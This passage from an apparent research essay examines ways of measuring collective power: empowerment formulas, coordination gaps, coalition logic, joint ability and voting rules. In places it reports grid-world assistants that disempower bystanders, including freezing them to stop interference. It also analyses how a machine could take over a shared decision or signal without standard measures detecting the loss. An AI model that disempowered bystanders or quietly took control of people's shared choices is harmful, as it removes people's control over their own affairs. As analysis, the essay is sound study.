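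Adding the pair to the formula for $P$ as if it were a third person isn't enough either. Before the takeover, Ana and Ben have 0 bits each and the pair has 3, so the sum is 1 + 1 + ⅛ and $P$ is −1.09. Afterwards, Ana and Ben have 1 bit each and the pair has 2, so the sum is ½ + ½ + ¼ and $P$ is −0.32. $P$ still rises because the formula gives most weight to whoever has least power, here the two individuals. A different formula might put more weight on the pair, but somebody would have to decide how many of a person's bits are worth one of a group's. The formula would also have to cover a great many groups, since thirty-three people can form about 8.6 billion. Any of these versions gives up individualism as the axiom states it, because $P$ would no longer depend only on the powers of individuals.

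### Bystanders and the reference policy

An individual-by-individual approach works better when the loss falls on someone in particular. In the grid-world experiments of Yang and colleagues, that person is the bystander whom the assistant isn't serving. The researchers compute the bystander's effective empowerment a few steps ahead and add it up over an episode, with later steps counting for slightly less. They then compare this total under the trained assistant with the total under a reference assistant in the same world:

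$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference}) - J_B(\text{trained})$$

If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Computing $D_B$ doesn't require knowing what the bystander wants, and it can be positive even if the bystander still ends up in the same places, as long as the bystander's own actions have less influence on where it ends up.

The experiments used five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, and the reference assistant chose its actions at random. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They also varied what the assistant could do, with 100 random layouts for each set of abilities. The percentages below are the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

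| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The researchers hypothesise that the 96 per cent figure arises because an assistant pursuing an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The assistant trained on empowerment already expects the bystander to wander at random, so it has less reason to freeze them.

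The other figures are harder to interpret because any fall in the bystander's total counts, however small. An assistant that was equally likely to help or harm bystanders would therefore score about 50 per cent. Most figures in the table aren't far from that, but 27 and 31 per cent are well below it. These two suggest that in most layouts those assistants left bystanders no worse off than a random assistant would have.

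The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of measure. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant never moves it because the user has no use for that corner. This counts as disempowerment because the reference is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which sometimes frees the bystander by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained one would not have reduced the bystander's power. Measuring a whole society this way would require the same choice. For example, comparing it with society ten years ago could give a different answer from comparing it with society as it would be now without AI.

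The method detects a loss only if some individual's figure falls. The published algorithm tries each of a person's possible first actions, lets everyone move at random after that, and records only where the person ends up on the grid, so a shared lamp would not appear in the result. Even if the algorithm did record the lamp, the takeover would leave Ana's figure unchanged, because the algorithm has Ben vote at random.

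### Maximising the sum

As a simple remedy, Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, equally weighted. They used 110 layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The summed objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 and made no significant difference to it in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward for reaching goals, and increased the bystander's. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and point out that nobody has a correct answer to how much weight each person should get. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each of them could take, which may be unrealistic.

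A plain sum ignores how equally power is distributed. Two people with 2 bits each score the same as a pair with 3 bits and 1, and an assistant could take away one person's last bit whenever that gave someone else slightly more than a bit. Heitzig and Potham's formula rules out this trade when both people start with 1 bit.

The sum of Ana's and Ben's empowerments is 2 bits both before and after the takeover, so an assistant that maximised the sum would be indifferent between leaving the shared lamp to the voters and taking it over. Yang and colleagues call their summed objective "joint empowerment" and credit it to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. In that 2020 paper, however, the term means the capacity of the joint action rather than a sum, and for Ana and Ben the takeover reduces this capacity from 3 bits to 2.

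## Treating the group as one agent with a joint action

The takeover of the lamp in the square shows up once we measure Ana and Ben together. On one view, a group's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its joint actions to what happens next, as if one person were pressing all the buttons. This measure avoids weighing one person's power against another's, because it assigns no figure to individuals. But it requires an assumption about how far the members can coordinate their actions, and that assumption can change the result severalfold.

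### Several senders and one receiver

In information theory, a multiple-access channel has several senders, each choosing its own signal, and a single receiver that gets the mixture and has to work out what each of them sent. Mobile phones transmitting to the same mast are an example. Capdepuy and colleagues model agents who share a world in the same way. The agents' actions combine in the next state of the world, which is a bottleneck because an action can affect what any agent senses only through that state.

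Their model has two agents with actions $A$ and $B$, and a result $R$. It covers a single step that always begins from the same state. A table of probabilities, $p(r|a,b)$, gives the chance of each result for each pair of actions. Two capacities follow from the table:

$$C_{\text{ind}} = \max_{p(a)\,p(b)} I(A,B;R) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{joint}} = \max_{p(a,b)} I(A,B;R)$$

The independent and joint capacities are each the most information that the two agents' actions together can put into the result. The agents must choose their actions separately for the independent capacity, which the paper calls total capacity, but may correlate them in any way for the joint capacity. Separate choices are a special case of correlated ones, so the independent capacity cannot exceed the joint capacity. The difference between the two is the coordination gap.

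### Left and right

Suppose the lamp in the square can now shine red or green, and Ana and Ben each have a left button and a right button. The lamp turns red if both press left and green if both press right. If they press different buttons, a fair coin toss decides the colour.

If Ana and Ben choose separately, they do best when each presses left half the time. The lamp is then equally likely to be red or green, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Half the time their buttons match and the presses determine the colour, and the other half 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the independent capacity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. They could match more often by both pressing left more often, but then the colour would be easier to guess in advance. If each pressed left 80 per cent of the time, they would match 68 per cent of the time, but the information would fall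 to 0.72 − 0.32 = 0.40 bits.

If they can coordinate, they both press left or both press right, with equal probability, and their choice always determines the lamp's state. The joint capacity is therefore 1 bit, and the coordination gap is 0.5 bits.

The gap depends on what happens when people fail to match. Suppose that after a mismatch the lamp stays dark instead of choosing a colour at random. There are now three distinguishable results, so the joint capacity is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits, while choosing actions by separate coin tosses already gives 1.5 bits. Mismatches do little harm here because the pair can cause them on purpose and see when they happen. Reaching the joint capacity takes only about 0.082 bits of correlation between the two actions but gains 0.085 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues were surprised that the gain slightly exceeds the correlation, and they could not explain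 it.

### How much coordination can add

To find out how much larger joint capacity can be than independent capacity, Capdepuy and colleagues searched a grid of channels with two actions for each agent and four possible results, allowing only probabilities in multiples of a quarter. For each of the four pairs of actions, there are 35 ways to spread the probability over the results, which gives 35⁴ = 1,500,625 channels. The joint capacity was never more than twice the independent capacity, and searches with other numbers of actions and results found no exception. Coordination exactly doubles the capacity of the left-right lamp, so the lamp is an extreme case among two-person channels of this size.

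The search doesn't prove that doubling is the limit. Capdepuy had already conjectured this limit for channels of this size in his 2010 doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, but reported that he could not prove it. He and his colleagues relate the conjecture to a 1987 theorem by Thomas about senders who can all observe what the receiver got and use this feedback to correlate their next signals. If the noise is normally distributed, such feedback can at most double the independent capacity, however many senders there are.

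Capdepuy and colleagues also classify channels by what the agents gain from coordinating. In a non-interfering channel, each agent affects a separate part of the result, as Ana and Ben do with their lamps at home. The joint and independent capacities are equal, and correlating the actions can only waste some of that capacity. Parity is their example of a weakly interfering channel. The two capacities are again equal, at 1 bit for the shared lamp, but a common signal lets the agents divide the bit differently. On some days Ana can keep her vote fixed while Ben chooses, and on other days they can swap, so each has half a bit on average. In a strongly interfering channel, such as the left-right lamp, the joint capacity is larger than the independent one.

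A small change in what people can do may move them from one class to another. In one example, two agents stand on a row of tiles and cannot occupy the same tile. If each must step left or right, both capacities are 2 bits, however close the agents are. If each may also stay put, the two capacities differ when the agents are close enough to collide. The capacities are 2.5 and 2.58 bits when the agents start side by side, and about 2.92 and 3 bits when one empty tile separates them. With two empty tiles between them, the agents cannot collide, and both capacities are about 3.17 bits. These differences are small, but the example does not indicate how large the difference would be for a real population.

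### Larger groups and more options

The limit of doubling no longer holds when there are more people. Suppose $n$ people each have a left and a right button. The lamp turns red if all of them press left and green if all of them press right. Otherwise, a coin toss decides its colour. The joint capacity is still 1 bit, because a group that can coordinate can produce either colour.

For people who choose separately, the two kinds of unanimity now exclude each other. A hundred people will all press left with reasonable probability only if each of them presses left nearly always, and then there is practically no chance that all of them press right. So the best they can do is lean one way, say left. Let $m$ be the probability that at least one person presses right. When that happens the lamp tosses its coin, so it turns green with probability $m/2$ and leaves one bit of uncertainty with probability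 $m$. Write $H(x)$ for the entropy of an event with probability $x$. The information is then

$$H\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right) - m$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1-m/2}{m/2} = 1, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{1-m/2}{m/2} = 4 \quad\text{and}\quad m = 0.4$$

At this point the information is $H(0.2) - 0.4 = \log_2 1.25 \approx 0.322$ bits. In a group of a hundred, each person would press right about once in two hundred times. The independent capacity approaches this limit quickly as the group grows. For three people it is already about 0.33 bits, a third of the joint capacity, and for a large crowd coordination multiplies capacity by about 3.1.

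The crowd's 0.32 bits give it only limited control. Its members can keep the lamp red, or somebody can break the unanimity and leave the colour to chance, but they cannot turn the lamp green on purpose. One person could provide all of this control by pressing right 40 per cent of the time while everyone else always pressed left. Even this takes some prior agreement, because the crowd could just as well lean towards right. If half of its members leaned each way, they would almost never be unanimous and the capacity would go unused. Independent capacity excludes correlation between people's choices when they act, but it assumes that their habits already fit together in the best possible way, so it can overstate what strangers would achieve.

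Adding options has a similar effect, even with two people. Suppose Ana and Ben have dials with 1,024 positions instead of buttons, and the lamp has 1,024 colours. If the dials match, the lamp takes the corresponding colour, and otherwise it takes a colour at random. Together, Ana and Ben can produce any colour they like, a capacity of 10 bits. If each tosses a coin to choose between the same two positions, they get about 1.5 bits. No way of choosing separately gives them more than 1.6 bits, because the lamp's colour can carry information only about which match occurred, if any, and the entropy of that is always below 1.6 bits. Coordination multiplies capacity more than sixfold in this example. The doubling limit therefore seems to apply only to channels with very few actions, and it doesn't show that a society's coordination gap is modest.

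### What a shared signal adds

People who choose at the same moment need a common source to match their actions, and Capdepuy and colleagues add one to their model as a variable $C$. Suppose a church bell rings on random mornings and Ana and Ben can both hear it. If they press left when it rings and right when it doesn't, they always match.

The researchers then asked how much information the two actions put into the result beyond what was already in the signal, which is $I(A,B;R|C)$. They proved that its maximum is the independent capacity:

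$$\max I(A,B;R|C) = C_{\text{ind}}$$

Only the bell links Ana's choice to Ben's, so on the mornings when it rings, they choose separately and can add at most the independent capacity. The same is true of the mornings when it doesn't ring, so the average over all mornings can't exceed the independent capacity either.

The bell influences the lamp only through the buttons, so we can divide the total information exactly into the part that comes from the bell and the part that the presses add:

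$$I(A,B;R) = I(C;R) + I(A,B;R|C)$$

The figures below are for a bell that rings on half of all mornings, and anyone who ignores it tosses a fair coin.

| How Ana and Ben choose | Total (bits) | From the bell | Added by the presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore the bell | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben follows it, Ana ignores it | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Both follow it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When both follow the bell, the total rises to 1 bit, but none of that information is new to anyone who has heard the bell. In the thesis, Capdepuy sampled many ways of using a common signal in three interfering channels, including the left-right one, and reached the same conclusion about the source of the gain. Coordination didn't raise the maximum information the agents could send independently of each other. The extra information came from the signal and from synergy, the part that only the two actions together reveal,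 and the signal appeared to contribute more. He adds that if the two actions belonged to one agent with two actuators, all of the information would count as that agent's own.

### Who controls the signal

Capdepuy and colleagues do not take this further, but their result suggests that the coordination gap is control that belongs to whoever sets the signal, which matters for measuring a people's control. If Ana and Ben follow the bell, the person who decides when to ring it can choose the colour of the lamp, and so has 1 bit of control over it.

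Joint capacity is a maximum over all the ways in which actions might be correlated, and it does not depend on where the correlation comes from. The left-right lamp has a joint capacity of 1 bit whether Ana and Ben agree on what to press, a dictator tells them both what to press, or a machine decides what each of them hears in the morning and they act on it. Similarly, a free assembly, a dictatorship and a population steered by a machine could have identical joint capacities, so long as their members have the same possible actions and these have the same effects.

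Joint capacity can therefore fail to detect a loss of control. If a machine takes over the lamp and ignores the buttons, the joint capacity falls from 1 bit to 0, as it should. If the machine takes over the bell instead, and Ana and Ben keep following it as they always have, the buttons still work as before. The joint capacity then stays at 1 bit and the independent capacity at 0.5 bits, even though the machine chooses the colour in both cases.

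One reply is that the bell-ringer has control only while Ana and Ben choose to listen. They still have their buttons and could ignore the bell at any time, so it may be right to keep crediting the pair with what they could do. This reply has some merit, and by the same reasoning a council that always votes no keeps its bit. But if Ana and Ben ignore the bell without finding another signal, they are back to 0.5 bits. They need a signal of their own to keep the full bit out of the machine's control.

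A group can make its own signal, and then it seems wrong to discount the signal's content as if it came from outside. The natural remedy is to measure from an earlier time, so that setting the signal counts as one of the group's actions. Suppose Ana announces "left" or "right" the night before and both of them follow her announcement. Measured from that evening, the pair has 1 bit and Ana supplies all of it. If instead each of them secretly writes yes or no, and they press left when the notes match, the pair still has 1 bit but neither of them controls the lamp alone. By measuring from an earlier time, we can tell whether the members set the signal and which of them did so, as long as somebody can list the actions that went into it.

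That is much harder for a society than for two people and a bell, because a society's shared signal may be a newspaper, a custom or a price. Capdepuy and colleagues leave how agents would make signals to future work. They point out that agents would have to send the signal through the same world they are trying to control, which would use up some of their capacity.

We could also drop the maximum and compute how much information people's actual choices add to the signals they receive. For Ana and Ben this would be 0 bits while they follow the bell, so the measure would reflect their dependence on it. But it would also be 0 if they had rung the bell themselves, and it would miss the loss to the habitual no-voters, like any measure of actual behaviour. We seem to need to know who sets the signal. Even then, treating the group as one agent assumes that its aims are consistent enough for it to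 use its joint capacity on purpose.

### Giving each agent its own capacity

Much of the research on empowerment in groups has avoided these problems by measuring every agent separately. The early experiments were simulations on grids. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv began with two agents on an eight-by-eight grid who could block each other's way and sense part of each other's position. Sensing more of the other's position raised an agent's empowerment, but only if the two could collide. With many agents on a larger grid, empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, because agents in a sparse crowd had little around them that their actions could noticeably affect, and agents in a dense crowd could hardly move.

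A thousand agents each moved towards whatever situation offered them the most empowerment. They formed dense clusters, membrane-like rings and pulsing patterns, none of which lasted. Capdepuy repeated this in his thesis with a more detailed sensor, and the agents reached only 0.53 to 0.60 bits of empowerment, compared with 0.40 for agents moving at random. When he instead searched for a single rule of behaviour that would be best for all of them, they reached 1.38 bits.

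He found a similar difference with two climbers on a mountain, who each succeed in climbing a level 10 per cent of the time alone and 70 per cent with the other's help. When he tuned each climber's behaviour to its own empowerment, typical results were 0.66 and 1.10 bits each. When he tuned both climbers to the sum, they usually reached 1.55 bits each and coordinated heavily. So people who each pursue their own control can end up with less of it than they could have had. Every figure here is still an individual's empowerment, or a sum or average of several.

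The method that Shah and colleagues published in April 2026 works for continuous movements and much larger groups. It treats the others' actions as noise by using an interference channel, which differs from the multiple-access channel in that every sender has its own receiver. An agent's empowerment is then

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \tfrac12 \ln |S_n + N_n| - \tfrac12 \ln |N_n|$$

$S_n$ and $N_n$ are covariance matrices. $S_n$ describes how widely the agent's own actions can spread its later sensor readings, and $N_n$ describes how widely sensor noise and everyone else's actions spread them. The bars denote determinants. The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

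The calculation approximates the motion as linear, so that small actions have proportionate effects. It then finds the best distribution of actions for each agent in turn, given a limit on effort and holding the others' distributions fixed. It repeats these rounds until no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing its distribution alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

Shah and colleagues tried this on two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each with a motor at its hinge. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. When the motors were about equal, both pendulums could get upright together, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. When the right-hand pendulum acted to raise the left-hand one's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand one could get upright with motors that were otherwise too weak.

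They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to line up with their neighbours. When the agents followed only this tendency, the flock settled on a common direction, and the average agent's empowerment over its own heading fell steadily. When each agent acted to keep its own empowerment high, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

The method produces a separate figure for each agent, and these figures can't be combined to recover the group's control, because each one counts the other agents' contributions as noise. If Ana and Ben each treat the other's press as noise, each has 0.19 bits of empowerment over the left-right lamp, and the sum of 0.38 bits is lower than even the independent capacity. With parity, each has 0 bits. The experiments also have no shared outcome for the group to control, because each agent's sensor records only its own angle or heading.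 These limits are not faults in the method, since Shah and colleagues designed it to explain how agents behave when each pursues its own empowerment.

Averages of such figures don't show what the group can do together, either. In the flock, average empowerment is lowest when everyone faces the same way. In the lattice of two-state sites described in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, average empowerment is highest when nearly all the sites are aligned and rarely change. Both averages are correct for the sensors involved, but neither shows whether the flock could turn together or the lattice could switch from one state to the other.

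Shah and colleagues offer one hypothesis about groups as wholes, which is that a group whose members have high empowerment is especially easy to steer towards an outside goal with small signals. They compare it to ants carrying a load together, where one ant that briefly has the right information can redirect the whole group. They haven't tested this, but if it is right, each member of a group could have high measured empowerment while the group as a whole is easy for someone else to control.

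## The power that depends on people coordinating

A group's joint capacity includes every outcome its members could produce together, even if they would never manage to act on a common plan. This breadth makes sense because an electorate that could remove its government has power over it even when voters re-elect it. But ten strangers at a bus stop could also do many things together, such as stopping anyone else from boarding, and it seems odd to call them powerful. A measure of collective control needs a way to distinguish the electorate from the strangers.

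### What a group can guarantee

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups decide, can describe collective power without measuring it in bits. *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (Moulin and Peleg, 1982) describes the power of a committee with an effectivity function. For each coalition, meaning any set of members, and each set of possible outcomes, the function specifies whether the coalition can force the final outcome into that set. In a yes-or-no majority vote among 101 people, any 51 can force either result, while 50 can force neither.

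"Force" has two meanings when people outside the coalition also act. Under alpha-effectivity, the coalition has a single joint plan that works whatever the others do. Under beta-effectivity, it has a reply that works against each thing the others might do, but may need a different reply in each case.

The game of matching pennies shows the difference between alpha- and beta-effectivity. Ana and Ben each put down a coin. Ana wins if both show the same side, and Ben wins if they differ. Ana cannot guarantee a match, because Ben might put down the opposite side. But whichever side Ben chooses, she has a choice that matches it, so she is beta-effective for a match but not alpha-effective. Ben is beta-effective for a difference in the same way. Both therefore have power, in the beta sense, over whether the coins match, though only one of them can win.

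The lamp in the square has the same structure. Ana can't guarantee any outcome, but whichever way Ben votes, she has a vote that produces the outcome she wants. She therefore controls the lamp only if she knows how he will vote.

For a coalition of everybody, the two kinds of effectivity coincide, because nobody is left to respond. In a world without chance, everybody together can force each of the distinguishable outcomes, and the joint capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of those outcomes. But the two kinds of effectivity can differ if something other than a person also acts. Suppose a machine gets a third vote on the lamp, which now comes on when the number of yes votes is odd. Ana and Ben can get the result they want if they know how the machine voted, but no pair of votes guarantees that result whatever the machine does. They therefore control the lamp if the machine votes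 in public the night before, while the machine controls it if it votes after seeing their votes.

Effectivity also shows a loss that the individual figures don't. When Ana, Ben and Cleo had three switches and two lamps, Ana and Ben could guarantee that the left lamp was on, whatever Cleo did. Ben and Cleo could do the same for the right lamp, and Ana and Cleo could guarantee that the two lamps matched. After the electrician's rewiring, no pair can guarantee anything about the lamps.

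*Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) introduced a formal language for alpha-effectivity. Each state of the world comes with a game, and playing the game leads to a new state. The formula $\langle C \rangle \varphi$ means that coalition $C$ can guarantee that $\varphi$ is true in the new state. In this language, which became known as coalition logic, we can derive some powers from others. For example, if Ana can guarantee that her lamp at home is on and Ben can guarantee the same for his, then together they can guarantee that both are on.

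That inference assumes that separate coalitions can always combine their available actions. This is one of three assumptions that *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies and removes. Cohen's locked room breaks it if we count leaving as an action, because any one of the ten can leave but no two can both leave. The second assumption is that a joint action by everybody always has a unique outcome. The left-right lamp breaks this one, because a coin toss decides the outcome when the buttons don't match. The third, that every coalition always has some joint action available, is harder to object to.

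### The stag hunt

Coalition logic leaves out how the members of a coalition find and settle on a plan. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (2017) traces this to an apparent assumption that the members can communicate with perfect reliability. Without such communication, a group may fail to reach an outcome that it has the power to guarantee and that all its members want.

The standard example is the stag hunt. Ten hunters can each go after a stag or after hares. If all ten go after the stag, each gets 4 meals. If anyone goes after hares instead, the stag escapes and those who went after it get nothing. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 meals whatever the others do. All ten prefer the joint hunt and together can guarantee its success, but a hunter acting alone can be sure of eating only by going after hares.

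Suppose a hunter thinks that each of the nine others will turn up with probability 0.9, independently. The chance that all nine do is $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$, so hunting the stag yields about 1.5 meals on average, roughly half as much as hunting hares. The stag is the better choice only if that chance exceeds ¾, which requires each of the nine to be about 97 per cent reliable. With a hundred hunters, each would have to be 99.7 per cent reliable. If everyone expects everyone else to hunt hares, nobody can do better by switching alone, so the group can go on eating 3 meals each indefinitely.

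Distrust is only one cause of such failures. The hunters may not know a plan that works, perhaps because nobody has realised that the stag can be trapped against the river. Or they may know several plans but be unable to agree on one. Suppose they can catch the stag in either the east or the west valley, as long as all ten go to the same one, and they can't talk beforehand. If each hunter tosses a coin, two hunters will end up in the same valley half the time, but ten will do so only once in 512 attempts on average, however much they trust one another.

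These causes have different remedies. A scout could find the trap by the river, and a church bell could settle the choice of valley, but a bell does little for hunters who doubt that the others will follow it. The coordination gap in bits measures only what matching choices add. It assumes that people know what their joint actions would do and trust each other to do their part.

In *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance define more strictly what a team can do. A team is jointly able to reach a goal if its members know enough to get there, despite gaps in what they know about the world or each other. A team may lack this ability even when a working plan exists, either because its members don't know the plan or because several plans clash and they can't choose parts that fit together.

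In this theory, each member rules out any action that never serves the goal better than some alternative, and then repeats this on the assumption that the others have done the same. If the goal is to catch the stag, all ten hunters rule out hunting hares, and they count as jointly able. If there are two valleys, nobody can rule out either one, because each is the better choice if the others go there, so the hunters don't count as jointly able. The theory doesn't capture distrust, because it concerns what the members could do if they chose to pursue the goal. Real hunters also want to eat, so each has a reason to fear being the only one who turns up.

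The stricter definition matters for detecting losses. A government that censors letters and bans meetings can destroy a group's joint ability while leaving every vote and switch in place, so an effectivity function that lists only votes and switches would not change.

### Many majorities at once

Voting makes some kinds of coordination easy. When there are only two options, enough people who want the same result can secure it by each voting for it. But it isn't obvious who has the power in such a vote. The political scientist William Riker argued that talk of the will of the people is often empty, drawing on a problem that appears with as few as three voters. Ingham (2013) takes up this challenge in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*.

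Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo decide by majority how to divide €90. An equal split gives each of them €30, but Ana and Ben would both prefer €45 each and nothing for Cleo. Cleo can then propose €50 for Ben and €40 for herself, which would leave them both better off. Ana can reply by proposing €45 each for herself and Cleo, and so on for ever. For any division, some majority prefers another one, so there seems to be no division that "the majority" wants. Theorists say that the core, the set of options that no majority would replace, is empty.

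In *Rule by Multiple Majorities*, Ingham (2019) answers that popular control doesn't require a single majority with a single will, because many overlapping majorities can have control at the same time. This is possible because a majority's control can be conditional on its members agreeing. Ana and Ben can secure any division they agree on, and each of the other two pairs can do the same. These powers never conflict, because any two pairs share a member, who can vote for only one proposal at a time. Ingham's *Social Choice and Popular Control* formalizes the argument with a model in which the core is empty and majorities control elected officials who only redistribute.

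This is a good answer to Riker, but it means that the power of different groups can't be added up. An electorate of 101 contains about $2 \times 10^{29}$ different majorities of exactly 51 people. Each of them can secure either result of a yes-or-no vote, which is 1 bit, and the whole electorate also has 1 bit. The answer also doesn't solve the problem of picking a plan. People who all want to remove an official may divide their votes among several challengers and fail.

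### Power with others

Some philosophers would attribute the power of a majority to its individual members. Abizadeh (2021), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, argues that power is a relation between an agent and outcomes, and that not all social power is power over other people. *Partners and Patients*, a critical reply, states his formula as a person's capacity to bring about an outcome with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. On this view, people can gain what Abizadeh calls the power of numbers by being among others disposed to act with them, even if they have no influence over those others.

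If he is right, a collective loss might show up in measures of individual power. When a machine takes over a decision, each member of a lasting majority loses the power they held jointly with the others, no matter how small their chance of casting the deciding vote was.

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, dispute this. They imagine regular votes on white supremacy in which 2,000,001 white voters always vote in favour and 1,000,000 black voters always vote against, so nobody's vote is ever decisive. Because Abizadeh also gives partial credit to a vote that contributes to a win without deciding it, they ask how much credit each voter could get if everyone else's vote stayed the same. A white voter who votes in favour is one of 2,000,001 on the winning side, and a black voter who switched to voting in favour would be one of 2,000,002. The two would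 get almost the same credit, and neither would get any by voting against.

We would have to suppose, to find a difference, that if one white voter had voted against, the others would have too, because only a shift in society that changed all their votes could have changed his. Ingham and Kolodny think this reasoning is a mistake when we assess what an agent has the power to do. Their example is a man who prays for rain on exactly the mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. We could say that if he had prayed on a dry day, the newspaper must have forecast rain, and so it would probably have rained, even though he has no power over the weather.

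They also describe five voters, one of whom usually loses. Most of the time the other four vote together against this person, but sometimes two of them change sides, and the usual loser's vote then decides the result. The two who never change sides win more often than not, but neither ever casts a deciding vote.

Abizadeh (2025) has since argued that someone can play a causal role in an outcome without making a difference to it, and that there is a kind of structural power that doesn't work through a person's intentional actions. Even so, Ingham and Kolodny seem to be right about individuals. It makes sense to ask what would happen if all the white voters changed their minds together, but that question is about the group. A measure that gives each member a share of the answer attributes the group's power to individuals.

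### Whether unused power counts

Ingham and Kolodny give another example, which resembles a stag hunt. A boss threatens to sack any worker who votes for a proposal to unionize if it fails, so nobody votes for it. They think it would be a cruel joke to tell each worker that she has the power, with the others, to pass the proposal. But they don't deny that the workers as a group have this power.

In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) gives reasons to doubt even that. On her account, a group can do something only if each of its members can do the necessary part. Four furniture removers can lift a piano off a trapped child because each can take a share of the weight. By contrast, she thinks the German military under Hitler probably lacked the ability to overthrow him, though it had weapons, training and physical closeness to him. Informants were everywhere and the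 likely penalty for treason was death, so no soldier could safely have begun to plan a coup. Nobody would have held the soldiers back by force, but she thinks they were prevented for all practical purposes.

This account treats a reign of terror as a loss of collective power, which is what we would want from a measure. But it requires a distinction that is hard to draw. One of the furniture removers may also expect the others to run away, yet the company still counts as able to lift the piano. The relevant difference seems to be that a remover who trusts the wrong person wastes some effort, while a soldier who does so loses his life. The workers risk their jobs and the hunters risk a day's food, and it is unclear how large a risk has to be before it removes an ability. Lawford-Smith also holds that a set of people is a collective only if it has some way of making decisions, which could exclude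 humanity altogether.

One alternative is to ignore fear and reluctance and ask whether people would succeed if they tried. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, objects that this makes it highly feasible for everyone on Earth who can touch their own nose to do so next Tuesday. It would be more feasible than scoring a planned goal in football, which takes skill and luck. By the same reasoning, we should seek world peace by having everyone be kind to each other rather than by reforming the United Nations' peacekeeping force.

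Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, accepts that humanity can touch its noses. If aliens threatened to destroy the planet unless we all did it, she points out, nobody would doubt that we could. On her analysis, a group that is not itself an agent can produce an outcome if each member is able to do their part in a pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it. Robustness rules out flukes, so fifty philosophers picked at random can't all hit the bull's-eye tonight, because in most similar situations at least one of them would miss. It also makes ability a matter of degree, so the East Germans of 1989 may have been more able to bring down the Berlin Wall than those of 1969. Collins counts abilities that people never use, so that nobody can plead inability when they merely lack the will.

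Her test is so permissive that it rules out little as beyond a crowd's power. On her account, the ten hunters can catch the stag even when there are two valleys and they have no way of choosing between them, because each hunter is able to go east. Her account also implies that the strangers at the bus stop can keep everyone else off the bus.

That consequence is a serious problem for republicans in Pettit's tradition, who regard anyone subject to others' unchecked power as unfree but also want citizens to have power over their rulers. *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett, 2019) sets out the dilemma, crediting it mainly to Thomas Simpson. If citizens have power merely because they might coordinate, then so does any crowd of strangers who might band together to keep someone out of a restaurant, and everybody would be unfree all the time. Republicans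 can't reply that such a plot is improbable, since they think a slave with a kind master is unfree even though the master probably won't interfere.

Ingham and Lovett answer that a group has an ability only if its members would actually coordinate if each of them valued the aim enough. A single person nearly always passes this test, because someone who cares enough about an aim will usually act on it. Strangers usually fail it, because even if each cares a great deal, they may have no reason to expect the others to act. Citizens can pass it if their institutions help them coordinate. A group can therefore have power it doesn't use if it lacks only the desire to use it, as with the council that always votes no. This looks like the best of these replies, because it distinguishes the electorate from the strangers without requiring anyone to exercise their power.

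Its drawback is that power then depends on what people expect of each other. Suppose the hunters come to value the stag at 8 meals instead of 4. If each hunter still thinks the others are each 90 per cent reliable, going after the stag is worth 3.1 meals on average, slightly more than the hares, and all ten will go. But if each is certain that somebody will stay away, no value is high enough to make them go. Two groups with the same options and tastes can therefore differ completely in their power, and a rumour about one unreliable hunter could be enough to make a powerful group powerless.

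## Voting rules and the power of a body to act

A rumour can stop the hunters from acting together because no rule fixes in advance whose agreement is enough. A parliament or committee has such rules. If the right members vote yes, the measure passes, whatever anyone expected. The sociologist James Coleman thought that these rules give a body a power to act, and that we can calculate this power from the rules alone. He set out the calculation in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), a paper for the research institute RAND, published in 1971.

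### A committee of three

A coalition here is the set of members who vote yes on a proposal. Each member is either in it or not, so $n$ members have $2^n$ possible coalitions, including the one with nobody in it. A coalition wins if the rules let it pass the proposal. If $w$ of the coalitions win, the body's power to act is

$$A = \frac{w}{2^n}$$

This is also the probability that a proposal would pass if every member tossed a fair coin.

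Coleman defined two further measures for each member. According to *Voting Power* (2012), he was perhaps the first to appreciate the difference between them. Let $\eta_i$ be the number of winning coalitions that would lose if member $i$ switched from yes to no. The power to prevent action, $P_i$, and the power to initiate it, $I_i$, are

$$P_i = \frac{\eta_i}{w} \qquad\qquad I_i = \frac{\eta_i}{2^n - w}$$

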